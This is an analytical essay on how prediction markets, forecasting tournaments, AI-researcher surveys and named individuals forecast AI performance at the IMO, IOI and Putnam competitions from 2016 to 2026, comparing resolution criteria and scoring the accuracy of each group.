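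OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the IMO had offered the company Lean versions of the 2025 problems months before the contest. OpenAI declined because it wasn't planning to use Lean. It would therefore have been ineligible for the Grand Challenge even if it had been willing to publish its model.

### Built before the contest, or by the end of the year

Christiano's forecast was about an AI built before the IMO whose problems it solved, while Yudkowsky's was about a capability existing by the end of 2025. The title of Manifold's market on their bet originally used a third deadline, "by 2025", which could mean before 2025 began. Manifold changed the title to "by the end of 2025" on 25 July 2024, the day Google DeepMind announced its silver-level score.

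Early in 2025, traders began to ask whether a new OpenAI model could win the bet with a gold on the 2024 paper. One argued that it should count if OpenAI could confirm that the model had never seen the problems. Another, Eric Neyman, thought the market should clearly settle as NO if a new model got gold on the 2024 paper but no model built before the 2025 contest got gold there. Christiano then said in the discussion on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he would judge only by the 2025 contest, and that he expected Yudkowsky to agree.

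The market's founder had decided that a statement from either Yudkowsky or Christiano would be enough for YES, although he would first give them time to confer. A YES share therefore paid out on whichever man's reading was more generous, so it should have cost at least as much as a bet on either man's own terms. Some traders worried about what would happen if neither man made a clear statement. Yudkowsky told them that he and Christiano would probably work out how their debate had ended, and would hopefully write it up in enough detail for the market to use.

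When OpenAI announced its 35 points, one commenter on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* thought the result didn't yet meet the bet's standards but was close to a win for Yudkowsky. Another thought it clearly showed the capability existed. Christiano confirmed the success, and Manifold settled the market as YES. The difference between the two men's terms did not matter. OpenAI announced its result three days after the second exam and Google DeepMind five days after, so neither had much time to build a new model once the problems were public.

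Manifold voided one version of the market on 9 December 2024, so nobody won or lost. This seems to have been a sweepstakes copy, in which traders could win prizes worth real money. A trader who asked why it had closed was told that the criteria weren't good enough for a sweepstakes market and that Manifold had converted the market in haste. The play-money version kept the same criteria.

Rules about timing are meant to stop an AI from learning the solutions in advance, but some forecasters wanted stricter conditions. A commenter on *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* gave a 30–35% chance that an AI would win by 2026 without training on any earlier contest problems. Google DeepMind's 2025 system would fail this condition because its developers had given it solutions to past problems. Kalshi allowed training on previous contest papers, since human contestants prepare the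 same way.

### Why an old paper counted at the IOI

In *When will an AI win a Gold Medal*, Metaculus user qumeric (2022) asked a question about the IOI. Metaculus accepted o3's score on the 2024 tasks as settling it. OpenAI had run that test after the contest, so the result would not have met Christiano's condition.

The rules of Manifold's market on the IOI, which used the same resolution criteria, show why the result was acceptable. The AI had to be tested on the most recent IOI at the time of the feat, which in February 2025 was still the 2024 contest. It also had to follow the contestants' time limits and submission rules, without internet access or having seen the problems. To make it easier to check that the AI hadn't seen them, its developers weren't supposed to use any data uploaded after the latest competition. But the AI did not have to exist before the contest.

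This condition, which many forecasters may not have thought about, accounts for almost two thirds of the crowd's apparent error. The final median was 298 days later than the date on which Metaculus settled the question. If the rules had required an AI built before the contest, the natural settlement date would have been 11 August 2025, when OpenAI announced its result at that year's IOI, and the median would have been 109 days late.

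Testing a model on the latest published exam paper is reasonable if somebody repeats the test on new problems. In 2021, Jason Rute described a version of this for the IMO Grand Challenge, in which researchers would avoid looking at the most recent problems until they tested their models, and the best models would take the next paper when it came out. OpenAI's IOI results roughly followed this pattern, although it used newer models for the second test. It scored well above the gold cutoff on the 2025 tasks, so the earlier result is unlikely to have come only from memorised solutions.

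### Who marked the proofs

Google DeepMind (2025) said it was among the first companies whose results IMO coordinators had "officially graded and certified", using the same criteria as for students. OpenAI had declined to take part in this process earlier in the year, according to The Sizzle, and relied on its own panel for grading.

In *IMO 2025*, sragavan99 (2025), a marker at the contest who had also helped with problem setting, objected to the word "official" and called such claims "misrepresentations at best". The marker thought that asking a few coordinators to check some proofs was very different from submitting them through a channel endorsed by everyone in charge of the problems and marking, and wanted an arbiter from outside the AI companies to set public conditions for such tests. The mathematician Terence Tao also warned against simple comparisons as long as the competing teams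 chose their own methods.

The marker objected to the procedure and didn't say that any of the proofs were wrong. Both companies' published proofs are therefore good evidence on a question about capability. If the question is about official recognition, only Google DeepMind has a strong claim, and the marker would dispute even that.

Most of the forecasting questions didn't specify who had to mark the proofs. Manifold's market on the 2025 contest required only a report in reliable publications within a month. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* required that an AI "must win Gold" in the competition. Taken literally, this was impossible because AI systems don't receive medals, but the market settled as YES for both the IMO and the IOI. Polymarket's wording was almost the same, but YES was worth a tenth of a cent there.

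By July 2026 companies had become more careful. NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* quoted RedNote as saying that no large language model had previously achieved a perfect score "under the IMO's official judging process". This condition let RedNote claim to be first even though Huawei announced a perfect score the same week and an investor reported four more from his own tests.

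### Five wordings compared

| What had to happen | Question or bet | When it happened |
|---|---|---|
| An AI built before the contest reaches gold level within the human time limits | Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet | 19 July 2025, when OpenAI announced its score |
| The same, with IMO coordinators marking the proofs | Google DeepMind's claim of official grading | 21 July 2025 |
| A model that outsiders could use before IMO 2025 reaches gold level on that paper | Manifold's market on public access | It didn't; settled as NO on 29 July 2025 |
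| A model that anyone can download reaches gold level | A loose reading of Metaculus' open-source question | November 2025 on published problems; arguably July 2026 on new ones |
| An open-source AI, released before the first day, reaches gold level with Lean proofs and within the time limits | IMO Grand Challenge | No known case |

An 80% forecast that "AI wins IMO gold by the end of 2025" would receive a log penalty of 0.3 bits under Christiano and Yudkowsky's terms, which is a very good score. Under the Grand Challenge's terms, the same forecast would receive a penalty of 2.3 bits, which is poor.

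### How to write a better question

Question writers can avoid most of these disputes by asking separately about capability, publication, openness and official recognition. The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence makes some of these distinctions in its rules for AI entrants, which separate open-weight and open-source models, proprietary models that the public can use, and proprietary models with restricted access or none (IOAI, 2026). Each organisation may enter up to three models, and only one may be internal.

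A question about capability should state the time limit, the number of attempts and who checks the proofs. It also needs a settlement date some months after its deadline, because a company can reach gold level in December and keep the result secret until spring. One trader on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* expected such secrecy if developers thought they were close to much more powerful AI. The question's writer therefore has to decide whether the date of the achievement or the date of the announcement counts.

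If a question requires the model to be public, the writer should say whether access for a few outside testers is enough and whether the model must be available before the contest. If it requires the model to be open, the writer should say whether the developer must release only the parameters or also the code and data. If it requires official recognition, the writer should name an organisation that has agreed to judge AI systems and say what happens if that organisation stops judging them. Polymarket and Kalshi both named a challenge whose rules were only a proposal.

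Separate questions also let readers check whether forecasts are consistent. Any open-source model is also publicly available, so an open-source model can't reach gold level before a publicly available one does. The median forecasts on Metaculus followed this order. In early July 2025, forecasters expected a publicly available model to reach gold in January 2026 and an open-source one more than five months later. By November the gap had shrunk to five weeks, probably because most forecasters now expected the July 2026 contest to settle both questions.

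## Forecasting tournaments and expert surveys

Anyone with an account can forecast on Metaculus or trade on Manifold, so a median or a price can move just because different people took part. The organisers of a tournament or survey choose whom to ask, and they can compare AI researchers with practised forecasters, pay people to take care, and ask everyone the same question at about the same time. Several tournaments and surveys between 2016 and 2023 covered competition mathematics. Most groups expected much slower progress than AI made, though some were much closer than others.

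### Forecasts of MATH scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four tests, including the MATH benchmark, which his research group had created. The forecasters used Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate probabilities. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool, divided among yearly deadlines from 30 June 2022 to 30 June 2025, with more money for later ones.

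The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%. Hypermind forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025. Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much progress, since most people would score below 50% on the benchmark. At least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. Steinhardt's student Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's IMO result in 2025, forecast less progress than the Hypermind forecasters did.

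Google published Minerva's score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the day of the first deadline. In ten months, AI had made progress that forecasters expected to take nearly four years. If Google had published a day later, the 2022 forecast would have looked much better, but the 2025 forecast would have looked just as bad.

The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, where they expected 57.1% and the best score was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. But progress on a video test was only somewhat faster than they expected, and progress on recognising images altered to fool an AI was somewhat slower.

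Hypermind's interface could have contributed to the error, because it limited how widely forecasters could spread their probability. But Eli Lifland, who took part, thought that even with better tools he would very probably have placed Minerva's score of 50.3% above his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, which faced no such limit. Minerva's 2022 score was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's distribution for 2026.

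A better criticism is that the forecasters read too much into the starting score. One commenter on the results noted that researchers had tried only two language models on MATH by then, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and had not used techniques such as having the model write out its reasoning. On an older language test called LAMBADA, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A low score on a new test may therefore be mainly a sign that few people have tried it. The commenter thought the forecasters should have given even a score of 80% more than a 5% chance, but admitted that this was said with hindsight.

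Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts, on 17 July 2022, of the best MATH and MMLU scores a year later. He extrapolated past progress, and he also listed possible improvements, such as larger models and more training on mathematics, and estimated how many points each would add. In June 2023 the best MATH score under the contest's rules was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution. The best MMLU score was GPT-4's 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. Most of the improvements he had listed happened, though he had expected only some of them to. He had also forgotten that larger models are usually trained on more data.

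The Metaculus crowd did slightly better than Steinhardt on the same two questions. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%. Steinhardt had called this too low in July 2022 because he estimated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%.

Two questions over one year are a weak test, and by then everybody had seen what Minerva could do. The surprise seems to have affected olympiad forecasts less. One commenter on the 2022 results was surprised that the forecast date on the Metaculus question about IMO gold had hardly moved.

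### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) between June and October 2022, so most of the participants' work came after Minerva. The tournament had 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, and its 172 questions covered AI, nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics. Rose Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, describes a four-stage process in which participants worked in teams. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants made their last changes on 31 October.

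The IMO question was in which year an AI would win a gold medal. Experts gave an 8.6% chance to what happened in July 2025, close to Paul Christiano's 8%, while superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Metaculus users' median forecast that summer was 2029, but they were forecasting a gold medal for an open-source AI, which is harder.

One participant told the others that forecasters in Steinhardt's exercise had predicted 12.7% and the actual score was 50.3%, and took this as a warning not to underestimate future progress. In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was only 55%, less than five points above what Minerva had already scored. Some may have run out of time or not heard of Minerva, whose score came out close to the deadline for first forecasts. The superforecasters raised their forecasts later in the tournament. The AI experts gave much higher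 forecasts from the start, and their final median for 2024 was 80%.

Each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments. The summaries that Hadshar collected are about AI progress in general and don't mention the olympiad, but they show how the participants thought. One team explained that members with early dates were projecting from the impressive models of the past year or two, while members with late dates were looking back on about 75 years of over-optimistic predictions about AI. Several teams noted that some experts expected deep learning to hit fundamental limits. By contrast, one team pointed out that AI researchers had recently been reaching milestones sooner than expected. Another admitted that most of its members "might drastically underestimate the near-future advances of AI".

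Decades of failed predictions are a good reason to doubt that human-level AI is close, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI will pass a particular exam, because programs have often mastered narrow tasks, such as chess or Go, without becoming generally intelligent. A forecaster who applied the same skepticism to the IMO would have been too confident that AI would fail.

Although the participants had months to debate and were rewarded for persuasion, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other side's views. The two groups disagreed most on the questions about AI. Minerva's score, by contrast, seems to have changed the superforecasters' minds about MATH within weeks, which would mean they were open to evidence but not to arguments about what the evidence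 would soon be.

The gap between the groups may be partly due to who happened to answer. Only five to nine domain experts answered the tournament's questions about when advanced AI would arrive, compared with about 30 superforecasters. If similar numbers answered the IMO question, one or two people could have moved the experts' median considerably.

The organisers' follow-up survey shows how unstable the forecasts of such small groups can be. They asked again how likely it was that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100. The domain experts' median fell from 25% in the tournament, with five people, to 5% in the follow-up, with 23. The superforecasters' median barely changed, from 2.75% with 34 people to 3% with 78. The follow-up offered no reward for accuracy, which might explain some of the difference, but the small sample is the more likely cause.

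The tournament's forecasts also did not reflect everything its participants knew. One participant had learned GPT-4's MMLU score many months before the public did, and so did not forecast on that question. When this person mentioned it online, another reader objected that forecasting sites should welcome inside information because it improves the forecasts. A third person replied that people who use such information break their promise to whoever trusted them with it.

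### When the experts were ahead

The Forecasting Research Institute scored forecasts of AI results on four tests: the IMO, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension with long passages. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
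| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| IMO gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | — |

The experts did better on all four. These results are far from independent, because all four depended on language models improving quickly, and anybody who expected that would have done well on all of them. If they were independent, a reader who had trusted both groups equally should now favour the experts by about 65 to 1, which is the four ratios multiplied together. The evidence actually favours the experts by somewhere between one of these ratios and their product, probably nearer the lower end.

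Steinhardt had reached the same ranking two years earlier by a different method. The tournament's questions covered scores in 2024 and 2030 but not 2023, so he used Metaculus forecasts from August 2023 as a stand-in for the truth. Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 15% chance that it would exceed the experts'. For MMLU the figures were 50% and 30%. A well-calibrated 95th percentile should have a 5% chance of being too low, so both groups had been overconfident. Overall, he ranked Metaculus and himself about equal, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind.

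Domain experts predicted AI progress more accurately than superforecasters did, but they were less accurate on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more from new technology in both fields, but progress was fast only in AI.

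This helps explain how the two groups could be about equally accurate over all 38 resolved questions while differing so much on AI. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which wasn't statistically significant. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant. The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and views about long-term risks.

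Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explained that many of the questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. The IMO question fit neither description. The no-change rule would have predicted that AI would still not win gold, and in 2022 there was hardly a trend for the other rule to extend.

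The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but no such evidence that it beat the trend. Taking the median cancels out individual errors in different directions, but on AI most participants erred in the same direction.

### AI researchers and the Putnam competition

Since 2016, Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, and her colleagues have asked AI researchers when an AI would perform as well as the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, the North American mathematics contest for undergraduates. They did not ask about the IMO.

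For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. Each milestone went to a random subset of them, and 45 people estimated when AI would match the best Putnam students. Their median was 33.8 years, or early 2050, though Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* converts it to 2051. The median for writing a New York Times bestseller was slightly earlier. Of the 32 milestones, only proving new theorems fit for a top mathematics journal had a later median, at 43.4 years.

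The survey's next two rounds had 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI at least an even chance of achieving 33 of 39 tasks within ten years, or by October 2033. The Putnam was one of the 33, though it ranked about thirtieth of the 39 in order of expected date. According to the preprint of the same paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the researchers put proving theorems fit for a top journal at 22 years, so they evidently thought contest problems were much easier for AI than research.

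In seven years, the expected date for the Putnam had moved at least 16 years earlier. This was unusual, since 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace's team compared with the 2016 survey had moved later. Most of the change had probably happened by 2022. Among respondents who gave dates, the expected date for the Putnam moved about 2.9 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, which could easily be chance (95% confidence interval: 4.9 years later to 10.8 years earlier).

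AI passed the milestone in 2025. In November, DeepSeek reported that DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the December 2024 Putnam, on which the best student scored 90. The problems had been public for almost a year, which could have raised the model's score, but probably not by the full 28-point margin. That same month, the median Metaculus forecast for when AI would get a perfect Putnam score, just two points higher, was March 2028.

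AI therefore took about nine and a half years from the first survey to match the best Putnam entrants, compared with the 34 years the researchers had expected, and about two years from the 2023 survey. The error in the 2023 survey is slightly larger than this suggests, because respondents were forecasting when the task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. By that definition, the task may have been feasible in late 2024, before anyone had done it.

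These dates deserve limited weight because the survey answers depended on how the question was worded. Half the respondents gave the years by which they thought an event would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 or 50 years. The two versions should lead to the same forecast, but the second produced later dates every time. In 2023, the date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 17 years away in the first version and 34 in the second. Grace's team did not know which version was more accurate and gave them equal weight.

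The error may also partly reflect who replied. In 2023, the share of industry researchers among respondents was only 61% of their share among non-respondents. Companies built the systems that later won gold, and their staff saw the results first. But employees usually see such results only months before the public, so this can't explain much of an error of decades.

The researchers did somewhat better on nearer milestones. Rethink Priorities' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* gave the 2016 forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 that somebody would get by always saying 50%. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that didn't as 0, so lower is better. The organisation described the work as a quick blog post, and had already revised the score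 from 0.19 after a change of mind about two milestones.

A reader who commented on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* harshly criticized the 2022 survey. Its respondents had predicted that AI would take about five years to reach several milestones that ChatGPT reached within months, and at least one that an AI had clearly reached before the survey came out. The reader suspected that the 2016 group had been lucky. Researchers who don't know that AI can already do something are unlikely to be good at predicting when it will reach the next milestone. The Putnam question went to people from every branch of machine learning, many of whom had no reason to follow work on mathematics.

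### Effort, rewards and old answers

The surveys had by far the largest samples, with around 250 answers per task in 2023, but few of those answers can have taken long. The 2016 survey was meant to take 12 minutes, and the researchers estimated that the 2023 survey took a median of 16 minutes. In that time, a respondent gave three numbers for each of four tasks and answered questions on the future of work, the pace of research and the risk of human extinction. Even if respondents spent half their time on the four tasks, they had about two minutes for each.

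Two minutes isn't enough to read one olympiad problem properly, and Christiano and Barnett had changed their minds because they read real problems. Averaging 250 responses instead of 45 reduces noise, but if nearly all the respondents are guessing from the same vague impression that contest mathematics is hard, the larger sample only measures that impression more precisely.

The surveys did not reward accuracy either. In 2023 the organisers tested a $50 payment on a small group, found that it raised the response rate, and offered it to everyone, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Respondents received it whatever they answered. Even with the payment, only 15% of the people they reached replied.

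The forecasters on Hypermind were paid for accuracy and still came last in Steinhardt's comparison, though he thought payment did help experts. In 2022 he had believed, based on hallway conversations, that AI researchers were even worse than professional forecasters at predicting progress. A year later, the experts who had written down numbers for a small reward turned out to have forecast better than the superforecasters. He attributed this partly to effort and partly to selection, because experts who volunteer a forecast may be the ones who know the subject. He concluded that people should trust experts' considered forecasts more than their casual remarks.

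The tournament had rewards and four months of discussion, but its participants spread their attention over many subjects. Nobody could change an answer after October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT 30 days later. By the 2025 IMO, the forecasts were nearly three years old. Because they were fixed, they are a fair test of foresight, but they were a poor guide for anyone who looked them up in the meantime. Metaculus users kept moving their median earlier after 2022, and some of the superforecasters would surely have moved too if the organisers had asked them again.

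Asking the same people repeatedly would show whether they respond to news in time, which can't be learned from a single tournament or from surveys with new respondents each time. The Forecasting Research Institute announced plans for such a panel, with experts forecasting AI progress at intervals. The next batch of questions from the 2022 tournament comes due in 2030.

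## Public statements by mathematicians, programmers and AI company staff

Survey respondents answered anonymously and within minutes, but other people made forecasts under their own names in interviews, talks and online discussions, where a mistake could embarrass them. Few gave both a date and a probability, so most of their forecasts can't be scored in bits. The table grades nine statements that are specific enough to check. A forecast is marked "late" if AI reached the milestone sooner than the speaker expected, and "early" if it took longer.

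| Speaker | Date | Forecast | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Selsam, a founder of the IMO Grand Challenge | September 2020 | The challenge becomes a serious effort in 2021 | Its committee was inactive for years | Early |
| Alexander Wei, then a doctoral student | August 2021 | A best MATH score of 30% by July 2025 | 50.3% in June 2022 | Late |
| Wei, in his first week at OpenAI | Before 2025 contest | IMO gold very unlikely in 2025 | Gold level in July 2025 | Late |
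| Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | February 2025 | OpenAI may have the top competitive programmer by the end of 2025 | Second at AtCoder, sixth at the IOI, first at the ICPC World Finals | Slightly early |
| An OpenAI researcher | About May 2025 | Less than a one-third chance of IMO gold that July | Gold level | Late |
| Andy Jiang, in the Lean community | June 2025 | At least 30 points for Google at the IMO, 8–21 for the best public models | 35 for Google, about 13 for the best public model | About right |
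| Thang Luong, Google DeepMind | Before 2025 contest | Bronze or silver at the IMO | Gold level | Late |
| Alexander Wang, IMO contestant | July 2025 | Even odds of full marks for AI in 2026 | Several AI models got full marks | About right |
| A mathematician at Brown University and Google DeepMind | July 2025 | Problems like the 2025 IMO's problem 6 defeat AI for at least ten more years | AI solved all six problems in July 2026 | Late |

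### Mathematicians before the first gold

When someone at a conference in April 2019 asked whether computers could solve IMO problems, Kevin Buzzard, who had won a gold medal in 1987, laughed. That September, in a discussion of the new IMO Grand Challenge, he wrote that his first thought had been that computers were "a million miles from this". By then he was less sure, because some IMO solutions had been straightforward to formalise and many proofs of inequalities are very short. He would not have been surprised if a program solved the occasional problem, but he called gold "a very very lofty ambition". He gave no dates, so his forecast is too vague to grade, but he was right that occasional solutions were closer than gold. OpenAI's prover solved two adapted IMO problems more than three years before any system reached gold level.

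Quanta Magazine's *At the Math Olympiad, Computers Prepare to Go for the Gold* (2020) suggested that the 2020 contest might be the last without an AI competitor. Selsam told the magazine that the Grand Challenge "becomes a real endeavor" the following year. His team planned to extend Lean's library of mathematics until Lean could express every IMO problem, and to collect formal proofs of dozens of old ones. But in *Current status?*, a discussion started by Lacker (2020), Buzzard confirmed in August 2023 that the Grand Challenge committee had not done anything in years. These forecasts were too early, but they were about how hard people would work on the problem, and nobody in the article said when an AI would win gold.

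Buzzard's guess about the method was better. He told Quanta that a computer might succeed by generating thousands of ideas and rejecting them until it found the right one. In 2024, AlphaProof found the answer to problem 6 in roughly this way.

Selsam changed his mind about AI proofs in ordinary language. According to Jason Rute, he had once thought them so difficult that he said he would resign if AI managed them. In January 2023 he told the Lean community that formal proof was now "the underdog". He argued that larger models reliably predicted text better, that this reliably made them more capable, and that there was still plenty of computing power and data to add. Formal proof, he said, needed a lot of hard work from people who had little incentive to do it. He agreed that current models were nowhere near the IMO, but expected ordinary-language mathematics to "eventually fall as a side-effect"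 of larger models.

Two and a half years ahead, Selsam made a good prediction of which approach would win, although OpenAI's 2025 result also depended on new training methods. Somebody asked him for his median year, but he doesn't seem to have answered, so his timing can't be graded.

Before Google's Minerva, Rute was 99% sure that the first AI to meet the challenge would use formal proofs, and afterwards he was 80% sure. If the 2025 results count, his logarithmic scoring penalty is 2.3 bits for the second forecast and would have been 6.6 for the first. Mario Carneiro, another member of the community, doubted that Selsam's trend could last, because models were becoming so expensive that nobody would find it worthwhile to run them on such problems. Siddhartha Gadgil answered that large models were becoming like power plants, which few companies build but most people use. Gadgil's answer held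 up better, since an open model reached gold level for 12 cents in Cline's tests in 2026.

Participants in the same discussion were gloomier that summer. A coordinator at the 2023 IMO had given problem 1 to ChatGPT, which produced nonsense and did not even guess the right answer. Joseph Myers suspected that this was more representative of current AI than the "misleading hype". Rute was unsure that any system would do much better, and Buzzard thought the IMO was too hard for all of them. These descriptions were probably accurate, and it would be unfair to grade them as forecasts. But they were no guide to the following summer's IMO, where Google DeepMind scored 28 points.

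Zhangir Azerbayev suspected in July 2023 that AI companies were no longer publishing their best ideas. An OpenAI paper had described a model that checks mathematical reasoning step by step, and he thought an obvious improvement was to use such a checker in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained its gold-level model of November 2025 in roughly this way. Azerbayev named no date and admitted that he might be "just being paranoid".

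AlphaProof's result surprised even mathematicians who followed the subject. Timothy Gowers told Google DeepMind that one of its constructions was "well beyond what I thought was state of the art". In *IMO results from Google DeepMind*, a discussion started by Wieser (2024), Buzzard joked that students would also solve more problems if they had three days, then conceded that the result "hammers SOTA" (state of the art). Both had underestimated what AI could already do, so any forecast they made would have started from too low an estimate.

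Jiang (2025), who is much less well known, made the most accurate detailed forecast of the 2025 scores in *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* on 28 June. Jiang predicted that Google's internal model would get at least 30 points, "probably closer to 42", because its predecessor had come so close to gold, and that the best public models would get 8 to 21. Jiang also thought it likely that OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI were preparing systems for the contest but might say nothing if they did badly. Google's score of 35 was slightly closer to 30 than to 42, but the forecast was otherwise very good.

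### What company staff expected

In August 2021 Wei made a forecast for his doctoral adviser, Jacob Steinhardt, that AI would score 30% on the MATH benchmark by July 2025. He thought everybody else was too optimistic. Minerva passed 30% within a year. Wei recalled the forecast when he announced OpenAI's gold-level score.

Wei also underestimated how soon his own employer would win IMO gold. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview with the three people most responsible for the result, he recalled that Noam Brown asked him in his first week when a model would do so. Wei thought it "really unlikely in 2025". His team started bringing its ideas together about six months before the interview, and began the final push for the contest only a couple of months before it.

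About two months before the contest, Brown was willing to bet on gold. An OpenAI colleague told him there was no chance and would gladly have accepted two-to-one odds against it, which implies that the colleague put the probability of gold below one third. They never bet, because the colleague thought betting against the team would be bad for morale. Sheryl Hsu, the third member of the team, said they knew gold was possible but felt the model had to improve quite a bit.

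For much of spring 2025, traders on Manifold gave gold at that year's contest more than a 50% chance, so some people inside OpenAI were less confident than the public. OpenAI staff disagreed about whether a new technique would be ready in time, and according to Brown, many remained sceptical even after it had produced strong early results. They knew what the model could do in May but had to guess how much it would improve by July.

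Google DeepMind was more confident in public. After the 2024 contest, it said it was on the verge of beating the world's best school students at mathematics, according to Castelvecchi in *DeepMind hits milestone in solving maths problems*. The forecast was about right if it meant gold level, which came a year later, but too early if it meant beating every student, since the best AI systems only tied with seven of them in 2026.

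The company's expectations for 2025 are harder to establish. The mathematician Patrick Massot told the Lean community in June that the AlphaProof team was not interested in competing, because a gold would surprise nobody and anything less would look like a failure. He added that this might be a bluff. Google did enter, with a different system. Luong, who led the effort, had told executives to expect bronze or silver, according to TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025).

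Most of these statements became public only after both companies had succeeded. People remember their doubts differently once they have won, and a victory that few people expected makes a better story. The late forecasts of Wei, Luong and Brown's colleague are therefore weaker evidence than forecasts published beforehand. Wei's 2021 forecast is an exception because it was part of a formal exercise.

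### Programmers and Altman's forecast

Competitive programmers seem to have made fewer forecasts than mathematicians did. When DeepMind announced AlphaCode in February 2022, Mike Mirzayanov, the founder of Codeforces, said that it had exceeded his expectations and compared it to a promising newcomer. He had been sceptical because even simple contest problems require a contestant to invent an algorithm. Petr Mitrichev, for years one of the world's strongest contestants, was also very impressed. Neither said when AI might catch up with the best contestants, so their statements can't be graded as forecasts.

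Altman made a more specific forecast at an event in Tokyo in February 2025, where he said that OpenAI might reach first place in the world rankings of competitive programmers by the end of the year. He said that its first reasoning model had ranked around one millionth, o3 had ranked 175th, and an unreleased model was at about 50th.

o3's ranking came from Codeforces, so that is the most natural test, but OpenAI does not seem to have published a first-place rating there in 2025. At other contests that year, people still beat OpenAI's systems at AtCoder and the IOI, but not at the ICPC.

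OpenAI beat every team at the ICPC more than three months before Altman's deadline. That result can be cited in his defense, but it doesn't establish that a model is the best individual programmer in the world, because the ICPC is for university students and many of the best programmers are too old to enter. The ranks Altman quoted also made the remaining improvement needed look small, when the very best contestants are far ahead of the one ranked fiftieth.

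The forecast was slightly early by the measure he used and right by another. He also said only that first place was possible, and later retellings that leave out the "maybe" make the statement sound like a promise. Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, afterwards made the more modest claim at a company event that OpenAI's models had gone in a year from roughly bronze at the IMO to gold-medal performance across high-school mathematics and programming competitions. This fits the results of summer 2025 whichever contest is used.

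### Forecasts for the 2026 contest

Wang, who had just won his third IMO gold medal, gave AI even odds of a perfect score in 2026. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026) and other reports then announced full marks for two Chinese companies, so his forecast lost one bit under logarithmic scoring. Manifold traders did a little better, at 60–70% for most of the year. A 50% forecast loses one bit whatever happens, but Wang had just sat the paper on which every AI system failed problem 6, and he was more open to rapid progress than some professionals were.

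The Brown University mathematician, a former IMO gold medallist, thought such problems would remain out of reach for at least another decade. The 2026 paper included a hard combinatorics problem, and several AI models solved it along with the other five. No 2026 problem was quite like the 2025 one about tiling a grid, so the forecast could still be defended, but that defence would be difficult to maintain for nine more years.

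TBPN Digest itself predicted that teenagers had outscored AI at the IMO "probably for the last time". That looks right so far, since the maximum score is 42.

Justin Asher, another member of the Lean community, predicted on the day of OpenAI's announcement that by the next IMO AI would find every problem trivial and "no one will care". He was nearly right about AI's ability. In Quanta Magazine's *What Is Math For in the Age of AI?* (2026), a panel discussion recorded that July, the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said he had expected no AI golds that summer because companies would no longer bother to compete. He said he could already get perfect IMO scores from GPT-5.6 by pushing a button. But at least two companies still cared, as Huawei and RedNote had announced their full marks only days before.

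### From olympiad problems to research

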